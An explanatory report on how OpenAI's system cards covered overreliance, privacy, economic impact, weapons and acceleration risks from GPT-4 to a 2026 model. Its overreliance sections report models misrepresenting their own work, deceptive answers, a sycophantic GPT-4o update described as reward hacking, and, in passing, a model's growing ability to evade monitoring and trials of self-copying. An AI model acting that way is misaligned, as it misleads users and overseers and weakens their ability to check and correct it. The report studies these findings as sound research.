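# What happened to the societal-risk sections of OpenAI's GPT-4 system card

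## What was the GPT-4 system card, and which risks to society did it cover?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text and can then answer questions and write prose and code. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023, and Fortune ran Guzman's *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023) that afternoon. OpenAI published two documents with the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is mostly about exam scores and benchmarks, while the *GPT-4 System Card*, which follows the report's appendix in the same file, is about the model's risks.

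A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its risks, the developer's tests and its safeguards. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI discussed whether the model would answer dangerous requests, but also wrote at length about wider risks, including lost jobs, users who stop checking what they read, and the chance that the release itself would push rivals into a race. The societal-risk sections are the passages on these wider risks and the ones on privacy and weapons. This report covers what happened to them between 2023 and late 2026.

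### Where the form came from

The earliest forerunner of the system card is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every trained model they release. They were thinking of systems such as commercial face recognition, where researchers had found high error rates for darker-skinned women only after the products were in use. A model card therefore mainly reports measured results for each group of people (by age, sex or skin type, for example) and for combinations of groups. The developer also states who built the model, what it is and isn't for, and what data went into it, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats. The paper includes two example cards, for a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

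Four years later, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that a card for a single model explains too little. A company can use the same image classifier to flag harmful posts or to recommend posts to users, and readers can't learn which from the classifier's own card. Meta's pilot card therefore described a whole product, the ranking of the Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposed that a system card include a diagram of all the components, links from the diagram to the individual model cards, and a walkthrough that follows one example input through the system. The intended readers included ordinary users. Meta published 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram in June 2023 (Meta, 2023).

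OpenAI took the name and the wider scope from earlier system cards, but little else. A footnote in the GPT-4 card credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and says that OpenAI's analysis often covers the system around the model (usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse). The card has no interactive diagram or walkthrough for users. It is closer to OpenAI's own "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations", an April 2022 document about an image generator that, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the company first opened to a limited number of trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to that older document at an address ending in the file name "system-card.md", so OpenAI was already using the term for it.

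The DALL·E 2 document covered the expected dangers of fake pictures, such as the disinformation and harassment that Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* picked out. More surprisingly, it also raised the worry about acceleration, eleven months before GPT-4. An article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about AI harms, quotes OpenAI's warning that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

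The GPT-4 documents omit a lot compared with the original idea of a model card. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had accepted that companies would keep proprietary techniques secret, so these omissions don't strictly violate their proposal. Still, the GPT-4 card oddly reverses the expected emphasis, with little about how OpenAI built the model and a good deal about the world into which OpenAI was releasing it.

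### How OpenAI made it

The system card's stated purpose was to outline GPT-4's safety problems and explain what OpenAI had done about them. OpenAI said it focused on dangers to encourage further work on measuring and reducing them, and that it was not claiming they outweigh the benefits. The card did not cover custom fine-tuning (further training of the model for a particular use) or image input. OpenAI later covered image input in its *GPTV System Card*.

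GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red teaming, a structured search for harmful or faulty behaviour in a model. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, fairness, law, education, healthcare, economics and human-computer interaction. OpenAI started with a guess about where the risk was highest, had the experts test those areas, then revised the guess and repeated the process as it added new safeguards.

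OpenAI was uneasy about the term "red team", which security specialists use more specifically for a group that plays the attacker against an organisation. It wrote that it was looking for clearer terminology so as not to give false assurance. But it continued to use the term broadly. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, addressed to the American standards agency, OpenAI used "red teaming" to cover probing by its own staff, by outsiders and by other AI models. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes that several other AI companies have also published their red-teaming practices.

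Alongside the experts' probing, OpenAI ran automated tests. It gave the model prompts designed to draw out hate speech or advice on self-harm or illegal acts, then used classifiers and human reviewers to judge how often the answers broke the rules. Because such tests are quick to repeat, OpenAI could compare one stage of training with the next.

Much of the card compares two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had only minimal safety training. "GPT-4-launch" had the further training for helpfulness and harmlessness that the card describes. OpenAI left out the raw base model because the experts found it hard to work with. The card shows both versions' answers to the same prompt side by side. When asked for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race, the early version wrote one with made-up scores, and the launch version also provided a script,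 after a caveat. OpenAI included this example to show that its safeguards had limits.

This method suits harms that a refusal can prevent. It is less useful for unemployment or an arms race between laboratories, where there is no bad answer to suppress. None of the five societal-risk sections includes a pair of early and launch responses.

OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive" and admitted that it had cherry-picked the examples. The experts mostly had university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought its way of finding them had probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. It had also designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English, from an American point of view. This seriously limits the societal-risk sections, because a model's effects on work or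 on relations between states are unlikely to look the same from Nairobi as from San Francisco.

### The twelve headings and what stood behind them

OpenAI sorted the risks it explored under twelve headings. The table lists them in the card's order, with the kind of evidence behind each and the five societal-risk sections in bold. That label is a convenience, because bias and disinformation also harm society, and OpenAI warned that its categories overlap.

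| Heading in the card | Evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | OpenAI scored the model: GPT-4-launch beat the latest GPT-3.5 by 19 percentage points at avoiding false claims about the world, and by 29 points at avoiding additions to a supplied text. |
| Harmful content | Experts probed the model, and automated tests showed an 82% lower tendency than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. |
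| Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service | Testers collected examples of stereotyping, and the technical report has benchmark scores by language. |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Experts probed the model, and OpenAI extrapolated from published studies of GPT-3. |
| **Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons** | Experts put questions to GPT-4 and to search engines and compared how long the research took. |
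| **Privacy** | OpenAI described sample tasks, such as matching a university email address to a phone number, without giving rates. |
| Cybersecurity | Outside specialists tried the model on software flaws and phishing, and OpenAI summarised their verdicts in words. |
| Potential for risky emergent behaviors | The Alignment Research Center, a research group, ran preliminary trials of whether earlier versions could copy themselves and gather resources. |
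| Interactions with other systems | One expert connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and had it find purchasable compounds; the rest is argument. |
| **Economic impacts** | OpenAI reviewed other people's research, added remarks from its launch partners and gave no measurement of GPT-4's own effects. |
| **Acceleration** | Forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions predicted how changes to the launch would affect racing, and OpenAI reported the direction of some answers without figures. |
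| **Overreliance** | OpenAI reasoned from the model's known errors and mentioned "early studies" without their data. |

OpenAI published scores for three of the twelve, and none of the three is in bold.

The weapons section comes closest of the five to an experiment. It compares GPT-4 with a search engine on time taken, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 saved several hours in some cases. But OpenAI left out the number of questions, the number of testers and the average time saved, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test or compare a later model's results with it. The test also covered only nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and conventional weapons appear only in the section's heading and a footnote.

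The sections on the economy and on overreliance are thinner. OpenAI had recruited specialists in economics and in human-computer interaction, yet it attributed no finding in either section to them. OpenAI may have done more work on these topics than it published. The credits of the technical report list four people under "Economic impact evaluation" and three under "Overreliance analysis", and name Pamela Mishkin as lead for evaluations on both topics. They also list three people for privacy, four for acceleration forecasting, and one, Sarah Shoker, for red teaming on weapons and national security. Several people appear more than once, so the lists name twelve individuals in total. Any numbers their evaluations produced are not in the card.

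OpenAI could not have tested some of these risks in March 2023. No company can observe a model's effect on wages before people have used it at work, and forecasting is a reasonable way to study an AI race that hasn't happened yet. The thin evidence still matters because discussion is easier to drop from later reports than test results are. A company can rerun a test on its next model, and readers will notice if the score is missing. They are less likely to notice when a discussion shrinks to a sentence or moves to a blog post.

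### What OpenAI asked for, and what it was already publishing elsewhere

The card ends with advice for other developers and a list of research OpenAI wanted to see. OpenAI urged developers to use several layers of safeguards, plan tests around real use, look for dangers that emerge only in more capable models, and expect sudden jumps in ability when users find new techniques. The research list began with the economic effects of AI and automation and the structures that would make the transition smoother for society, followed by ways for the wider public to help decide how these models should behave. OpenAI also asked for evaluations of risky emergent behaviour, work on understanding the inner workings of models, and effective ways to promote AI literacy, so that people examine a model's output with appropriate suspicion.

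The requests on economic impact and literacy both relate to the societal-risk sections, literacy because it is one remedy for overreliance. The requests were addressed to "OpenAI, other labs, and academia." In them, OpenAI did not commit to covering the same subjects again in its next model's system card.

The last lines refer readers to four pieces of OpenAI's work outside the card, on disinformation, misuse, education, and the economy and labour market. At least two were older than GPT-4: the lessons on misuse date from March 2022, and the study of disinformation campaigns from January 2023. So OpenAI was already publishing on societal risk in separate places when it wrote its broadest card. Where topics later moved out of the cards, OpenAI was continuing a practice that existed in 2023.

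OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it would "soon" publish recommendations on how society could prepare for AI's effects, initial ideas for projecting AI's economic impact, and further thoughts on social and economic implications, including the need for effective regulation.

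## Which later OpenAI cards kept these topics, and which left them out?

OpenAI's later cards kept some of the five topics and cut back or dropped others. Biological weapons stayed, with more rigorous tests, and overreliance came back as a concern about emotional attachment. The August 2024 card gave economic impacts only a few words, and its body did not discuss racing between laboratories.

Four cards show the change. OpenAI published the first, for GPT-4, in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) followed seventeen months later, for a model that takes in and produces speech, text and images. OpenAI (2025) released the card for GPT-4.5, then its largest model, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September 2026, describes the most capable model the company had broadly released by then.

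### The coding rule and the table

Each cell in the table has one of five codes. If more than one code fits, the cell has the one highest on this list.

- Own section: a heading names the topic or a recognisable part of it, and the text below discusses the risk.
- Measured under another name: OpenAI reports a test that bears on the topic, under a heading that doesn't name it.
- Mentioned only: the topic comes up in passing.
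- Absent: the body of the card, appendices aside, has nothing on the topic.
- Open: neither presence nor absence is confirmed.

| Card | Overreliance | Privacy | Economic impacts | Weapons | Acceleration risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Own section | Own section | Own section | Own section (tests on unconventional weapons only) | Own section |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Own section (emotional reliance) | Measured under another name (speaker identification) | Mentioned only | Own section (biological threats) | Absent |
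| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Open | Mentioned (filtering of training data) | Open | Own section (chemical and biological threats) | Open |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Measured under another name (emotional reliance) | Mentioned (filtering of training data) | Open | Own section (biological and chemical threats) | Open |

The codes for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra are minimums, so those cards may give a topic more space than the table shows. The table leaves out GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that reads images), the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini, and the GPT-5 series. It can therefore show the direction of change but not the month in which OpenAI dropped a topic.

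A card's headings don't reliably show which topics it covers. The GPT-4 card has an example under "Harmful content" in which the early version of the model pointed a user to websites selling unlicensed firearms and the launch version refused. The section with "conventional weapons" in its title has no such test. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that it discussed societal impacts "throughout" the document, and gave fraud, disinformation, surveillance and uneven performance as examples.

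Searching for key words has the opposite problem of producing false matches. "Acceleration" in the GPT-4o card means faster science, while the GPT-4 section of that name was about a release that pushes rivals to hurry. The Astra card has a category called AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. That is also a different risk, since a model that is useless for AI research could still start a race if its release alarmed competitors. Neither passage counts towards the acceleration column.

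Hallucination tests, which OpenAI reported for both GPT-4.5 and Astra, were harder to classify. False answers are a reason to worry about trusting a model, but a hallucination score measures how often the model is wrong, not whether users notice, which is the concern with overreliance. The two can even move in opposite directions. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who have found it reliable stop checking. The table keeps the two topics separate, as OpenAI's headings did in 2023.

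PersonQA, one of the hallucination tests for GPT-4.5, is also easy to mistake for a privacy test. It contains questions about people that can be answered with publicly available facts, and OpenAI counted a correct answer as a success. For privacy, though, a model that remembers a lot about people is part of the hazard, so the GPT-4.5 cell is based only on a remark about reducing personal information in the training data.

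For Astra, OpenAI also tested whether the model leaks data while working in email, messaging and sales software. A more generous coder might count this as privacy, but the question in 2023 was mainly whether someone could use the model to identify a person, and leaks from office software needn't involve personal information.

A reference back to an older card doesn't count as coverage either. OpenAI said in a footnote that, for text and vision, it had found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. Reading this as keeping the old sections in force is reasonable for a refusal test that OpenAI can run again, but much less so for economic effects. GPT-4o cost developers half as much as GPT-4 Turbo, its immediate predecessor, and could hold a spoken conversation, and both affect what work people use it for.

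### What "Societal Impacts" contained in August 2024

The August 2024 GPT-4o card still has a chapter called "Societal Impacts", which runs from page 19 to page 25 and makes up roughly a fifth of the main text. But its content is quite different from that of the GPT-4 sections.

OpenAI opened the chapter by surveying the impacts researchers had discussed. It listed harms, including disinformation, environmental damage, attachment, misuse and loss of control, then benefits in areas such as healthcare and climate. Economic impacts came at the end, in a parenthesis on "large-scale transformations", with three citations and no comment. OpenAI mentioned them once more in the card's conclusion, among the areas where it hoped the card would encourage further exploration. It reported no findings of its own about GPT-4o and work.

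OpenAI then announced three case studies, on attachment, health and natural science. The chapter actually has four, because a section on underrepresented languages follows.

Only the case study on attachment, "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", derives from one of the five GPT-4 topics. It concerns people who treat a talking model as a companion. OpenAI based it on the language that some early testers used with the model and on reasoning about what might happen over longer periods. The older worry about misplaced trust remains in a few sentences on how a humanlike voice might make false answers more convincing. OpenAI said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

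For the health case study, OpenAI ran 22 text-based evaluations drawn from 11 datasets, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo on 21 of the 22. On one set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 89.4%. OpenAI cautioned that these tests measure clinical knowledge and don't show whether the model is useful in a real clinic.

OpenAI relied on expert red teamers to assess GPT-4o's scientific abilities. One found that the model could follow research-level quantum physics and thought it would make a more intelligent brainstorming partner. The model was less reliable with scientific figures and often made mistakes on complicated ones with several panels.

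For the language case study, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and fluent speakers to translate two existing benchmarks into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and to write a new reading test for three of the five. GPT-4o narrowed the performance gap between these languages and English. OpenAI's text wrongly states that accuracy in Hausa on a set of grade-school science questions rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o. Its own table gives those figures for Amharic and shows that Hausa rose from 26.1% to 75.4%.

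Three of the four case studies under "Societal Impacts" are mostly about what the model can do and whom it might help, whereas all twelve headings in the GPT-4 card were risks. Benefits are worth reporting, and better performance in Amharic matters a great deal to people who speak it, but the section mostly does not continue the 2023 discussion. The part on emotional reliance comes closest to that discussion and has the weakest evidence.

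The GPT-4o card covered privacy and weapons in other sections. For most of the new risks from speech, OpenAI described the risk, a mitigation and an evaluation in a fixed format. Voice privacy fits this format well because the model should refuse to identify a private person from a recording, and OpenAI can count how often it refuses. OpenAI covered biological weapons under its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. When OpenAI published the card, the framework had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy.

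### The cards after August 2024

The GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, is the latest one confirmed to have a "Societal Impacts" section, so the practice lasted until at least then.

The GPT-4.5 card, published six months after the GPT-4o card, shows signs of a change. OpenAI had said in the GPT-4o card's introduction that it would discuss potential societal impacts. The GPT-4.5 introduction instead says the card will describe how OpenAI built the model, evaluated its capabilities and strengthened its safety. This doesn't prove that the rest of the card leaves out societal impacts, but it indicates what OpenAI thought the card was for.

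The testing had changed too. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. Their self-reported fields included economics, sociology, anthropology and human-computer interaction. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI chose not to prioritise direct human red teaming. It reused difficult prompts from the testing of two recent systems, the small reasoning model o3-mini and the research agent deep research, because models still did badly on them. The prompts covered topics such as extremism, self-harm, political persuasion and planning attacks. Reusing prompts is a sensible way to check for known failures, but an economist with free use of the model might notice a new effect on somebody's job or habits that this method would miss.

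The gap is most visible for emotional reliance. OpenAI's testers called GPT-4.5 warm and intuitive, and the company advertised the model's improved emotional intelligence, so the August 2024 question about reliance mattered here. But none of the tests in the card's safety evaluations chapter covers users becoming attached to the model.

By September 2026, OpenAI was covering emotional reliance again. It reported scores for Astra in two places, once for users under 18 and once in long simulated conversations with adults and others who push the model towards bad answers. These scores came with little discussion, whereas an earlier card had discussed the topic without giving any numbers.

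Astra's card begins with seven points that OpenAI called the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. They cover cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation by users, alignment (whether the model stays within its instructions and authority), monitoring for misbehaviour, the model's growing ability to evade that monitoring, conduct in browsers and workplaces, and responses to high-risk requests. The workplace point is about damage an agent could do at work, such as making unauthorised payments or destroying data. None of the points covers jobs, wages or competition between laboratories.

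It is fair to say that coverage of the societal topics narrowed, but the cards as a whole did not get thinner, so OpenAI can't have been short of space. The Astra card has more than 40 figures, many of them on whether a monitor can follow the model's written reasoning. The 2023 card had no heading for that subject, and the Astra card covers it in far more detail than anything OpenAI published with GPT-4.

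### Four tests for a topic that moved

A topic that leaves the cards may have gone to one of OpenAI's other publications, and it would be unfair to call it dropped because it changed address. It would also be too generous to accept any later blog post on a related theme. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Does the later text ask the same question as the GPT-4 section?
2. Does it concern a named model?
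3. Did OpenAI publish it by the time of the model's release?
4. Does OpenAI return to the question for later models?

A text that fails the first test covers a different topic, even if its title is similar. A text that passes the first test but fails another may be excellent research, possibly better than the section it replaced, but it doesn't inform people about a particular model when they are deciding whether and how to use it.

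The third test uses the date of each passage, because OpenAI may publish a card after the model is already in use, or edit it later. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card on 8 August 2024, when the text-only version of the model was already in use. It published the Astra card on the day of release and then kept editing it. On 22 September it corrected the health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A passage added in late September can't have informed anyone on 3 September.

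No later card in the table has a section on "proliferation", so at first glance the topic of unconventional weapons seems to have disappeared.

At least for biology, OpenAI continued to examine how much its models add to what people can already look up. In 2023, it compared GPT-4 with search engines and concluded that the main danger was quicker access to public but hard-to-find information, in a form a non-expert could understand. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran a controlled experiment in which experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat. It randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a special version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The questions, designed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covered the process from the first idea to the release of an agent. OpenAI scored the answers, whereas in 2023 it had compared research times.

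By the time of Astra, OpenAI was testing the 2023 question only by proxy. It still asked whether a model could give meaningful help to a novice, but the four evaluations it ran for that threshold tested the model by itself on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, mostly comparing its scores with those of human experts. The reasoning is that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice lacks. OpenAI acknowledged that further studies with people in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

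The GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Astra cards easily pass the second test, since each includes results for the model in its title. The GPT-4.5 and Astra cards were published when their models were released, but the GPT-4o card came out after people could already use the text version. The question appears in all three later cards, which span more than two years.

OpenAI can keep covering a topic while changing the tests it uses. In the Astra card, it retired two older biological evaluations and introduced three new ones. It published the retired tests' scores one last time and explained what was wrong with them. In one test, some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that there was only one right answer.

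The later cards kept biological weapons under a different heading, but they did not keep everything from the old section. In 2023 the red teamers also tested nuclear, radiological and chemical questions. The threat-creation tests in the body of the GPT-4o card are all biological, and the corresponding category in the Astra card is called "Biological and Chemical".

The bracketed mention of economic impacts in the GPT-4o card fails the first test, because OpenAI cited other research there without asking anything about the model. OpenAI also didn't explain why the topic no longer had its own section, as it did in 2023, though it later gave such an explanation for the two biological evaluations.

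## What happened to overreliance?

OpenAI continued to work on overreliance after GPT-4, mostly by testing its models rather than the people using them. Later system cards include results on how often the models get facts wrong, flatter users or encourage emotional dependence, and those results have mostly improved. OpenAI has published much less about the main worry in 2023, which was that people would stop checking what they read and lose skills.

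### The argument in the GPT-4 card

Overreliance is when users trust or depend on a model so much that they miss its errors or their own skills decline. OpenAI started from GPT-4's known faults, which were that it made up facts, stuck to its mistakes and sometimes did tasks wrongly. Its errors were also more convincing than those of earlier GPT models, because it stated them in an authoritative tone or surrounded them with accurate details.

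OpenAI expected users to become less watchful as they got comfortable with the model. Some would also use it in fields they didn't know, where they were unlikely to spot mistakes. Growing dependence could keep people from learning new skills, or even make them lose important ones they already had.

OpenAI concluded from this that overreliance "likely increases with model capability and reach". A better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so an ordinary person trusts it more and has a harder time catching the mistakes that remain. This makes overreliance awkward for a developer to fix, because the obvious remedy, a more accurate model, is also one of the causes.

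Warnings may not help either. GPT-4 often hedged its answers, and OpenAI reported that some of its early studies suggested this caution could foster overreliance, because users came to trust a model that seemed careful. GPT-4 also didn't always hedge when it should have, and users might pay less attention to the hedges over time. OpenAI named only two existing safeguards against overreliance, documentation and hedging language. If the early studies were right, the hedging was making the problem worse. Without the data, readers can't tell how large the effect was or how seriously to take it.

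OpenAI had also changed how GPT-4 refused requests, making it stricter about forbidden requests and more willing to help with harmless ones. This was partly to discourage users from disregarding refusals. OpenAI was also considering "underreliance", where people give a model's output too little weight. When a model refuses harmless requests, people learn to ignore its justified refusals too.

OpenAI left much of the remaining work to the developers who build products on its models, writing that reducing overreliance depends especially on them. It asked them to explain to users what their systems can and can't do, tell people to evaluate the output critically, and avoid implying that the model is human. It also urged them to consider how changes in the model's style, tone or perceived personality might affect users.

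This division of labour makes sense for a product like a legal research tool, whose maker knows the users and how a mistake would harm them. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, with no other developer involved, so for that product all of this advice applied to OpenAI.

### Factual errors

OpenAI has tested its models for hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, since the GPT-4 card. Besides the internal scores in that card, OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60% on TruthfulQA, up from 30% for an earlier version of the model. TruthfulQA is a public set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* included hallucinations among the standard subjects of its safety evaluations.

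OpenAI's testing was more elaborate by August 2025. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave the models web access and prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. A separate language model, also with web access, then checked the answers for factual errors. The share of claims containing an error was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast version than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for its reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3. Answers with at least one major error were 44% less common for the fast version and 78% less common for the reasoning version.

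OpenAI also used SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. The results are relevant to overreliance because they show how often a model gives no answer. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from the GPT-5 card, and the last is 100% minus their sum.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 46% | 47% | 7% |
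| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5, small reasoning version | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The small reasoning model got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but it was wrong only about a third as often, because it left half of the questions unanswered. This helps users because a missing answer, unlike a confident wrong one, gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

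The improvement didn't extend to ChatGPT's default model on SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports that an updated version of the model got 44% of the questions right and 52% wrong, the same scores it lists for GPT-4o. The August version did slightly better, but differences of two or three points may well be noise. OpenAI also ran the August test without web search, which ChatGPT has by default.

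In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It checked whether the new model made any error in its reply and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is a good way to find out whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but it is less useful for measuring overreliance because users who believed a false answer had no reason to flag it, so the sample leaves out their conversations.

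Automated checking of ordinary conversations avoids this problem. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI ran privacy-preserving monitors on ChatGPT's health answers and found that the share with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71%. The monitors can catch an error even if the user missed it, but they don't show whether the user did.

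Models that carry out tasks can also make false statements about their own work. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI asked o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 questions about images that had been removed. o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. On coding tasks that an obstacle made impossible to complete, the rates were 47% and 17%. In a large set of conversations typical of real use, a monitor that checked the models' written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

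These tests are closer to the 2023 argument than most hallucination scores are, because inadequate oversight was one of the original concerns. A programmer who reads that the code passed its tests is less likely to run the tests again. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that a model that misrepresents its work makes it harder for people to supervise it. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did.

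### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when that makes its answers less accurate or goes against the user's interest. The GPT-4 card covers it in one footnote, in a passage on bias. There, OpenAI described it as repeating back a user's preferred answer and noted that it can get worse as models get larger. The overreliance section doesn't mention sycophancy, though the two problems are closely related, because disagreement might prompt people to reconsider and a sycophantic model is less likely to disagree.

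On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it started to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It lists emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns, together with mental health and risky behaviour.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an explanation the company published on 29 April. OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

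Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted. In its view, the model learned to please people immediately rather than help them. The brief also criticises OpenAI for releasing the update despite recognised issues, even though the company's published rules for its models included "don't be sycophantic".

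This is decent evidence for the 2023 argument about trust, because if people reliably marked down empty agreement, their ratings would have pushed the model away from it. The episode also shows how hard OpenAI's own advice was to follow. In 2023 the company asked developers to consider how changing a model's personality might affect users, and two years later it made such a change itself and had to reverse it.

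OpenAI first withdrew the update and adjusted the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. It later noted in the GPT-5 card that system prompts have a limited effect compared with further training. For GPT-5, it therefore scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better).

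In early trials with real users, OpenAI also found that sycophantic responses were less common with GPT-5's fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary, but they are more persuasive than the scores on fixed messages because they come from actual conversations. However, OpenAI trained the model against a sycophancy score. If the graders in the tests miss similar kinds of flattery to the grader used in training, the model may still flatter users in ways the tests don't detect.

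### Attachment

OpenAI's system cards began to cover emotional reliance, a user's attachment to or dependence on a model for company or support, when GPT-4o introduced voice. OpenAI quoted one early tester as telling the model, "This is our last day together." Such remarks seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it said that talking to a model might reduce users' need for human contact or affect healthy relationships, though it might also benefit lonely people. It could also change users' manners, since they can interrupt GPT-4o whenever they like, which would be rude with a person.

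OpenAI also pointed to a conflict with its own product plans, since a model that remembers personal details and does things for its user makes for "a compelling product experience" but also creates the potential for over-reliance. It had promised further study, and wanted that work to cover more diverse users and to include independent academic research as well as its own.

OpenAI followed through seven months later, in March 2025, by publishing two connected studies with the MIT Media Lab. For one, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. Very heavy users were also more likely to report signs of dependence.

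The other study was a randomised trial in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People using voice at first seemed less lonely and dependent than those using text, but the difference shrank among heavy users. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

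That last result may only mean that lonely people talked to ChatGPT more, because the researchers randomised the voice and the type of conversation but largely let participants decide how much to use it. The trial also had no comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot. Even so, it is the best evidence OpenAI has produced on any part of overreliance, because it measured outcomes in people's lives rather than the model's answers.

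OpenAI's system cards took longer to cover the subject. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependency was particularly hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that it was asking clinicians and researchers in human-computer interaction to review its definitions and tests. The card does include an outside assessment by Microsoft's red team, which tested GPT-5's reasoning version for several psychological harms, including emotional entanglement and dependency. The team found room for improvement in how the model responds to some situations in which a person appears to be in distress.

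On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with an update of 3 October. More than 170 mental health experts had advised the company on the update. The share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on the new test for emotional reliance, and from 27.3% to 92.6% on a test with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

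These are large gains, but OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The August model was therefore likely to score low, and some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. The addendum doesn't give the number of conversations in each test. OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent average use.

*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the blog post that accompanied the addendum, gives separate estimates for average use. It estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. When conversations are this rare, a small difference in how the company measures them can change the result a lot.

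In 2026 OpenAI extended the tests with its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18, included in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. OpenAI also explained there that it runs its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most people use the models that way. This was sensible, since a score from a slow and expensive setting would be a poor guide to the typical conversation.

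OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users believed to be under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real-world relationships. The model should not encourage exclusive relationships or dependence in users of any age. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the card's long simulated conversations, in which OpenAI scored every reply. Its standard tests score only the last one.

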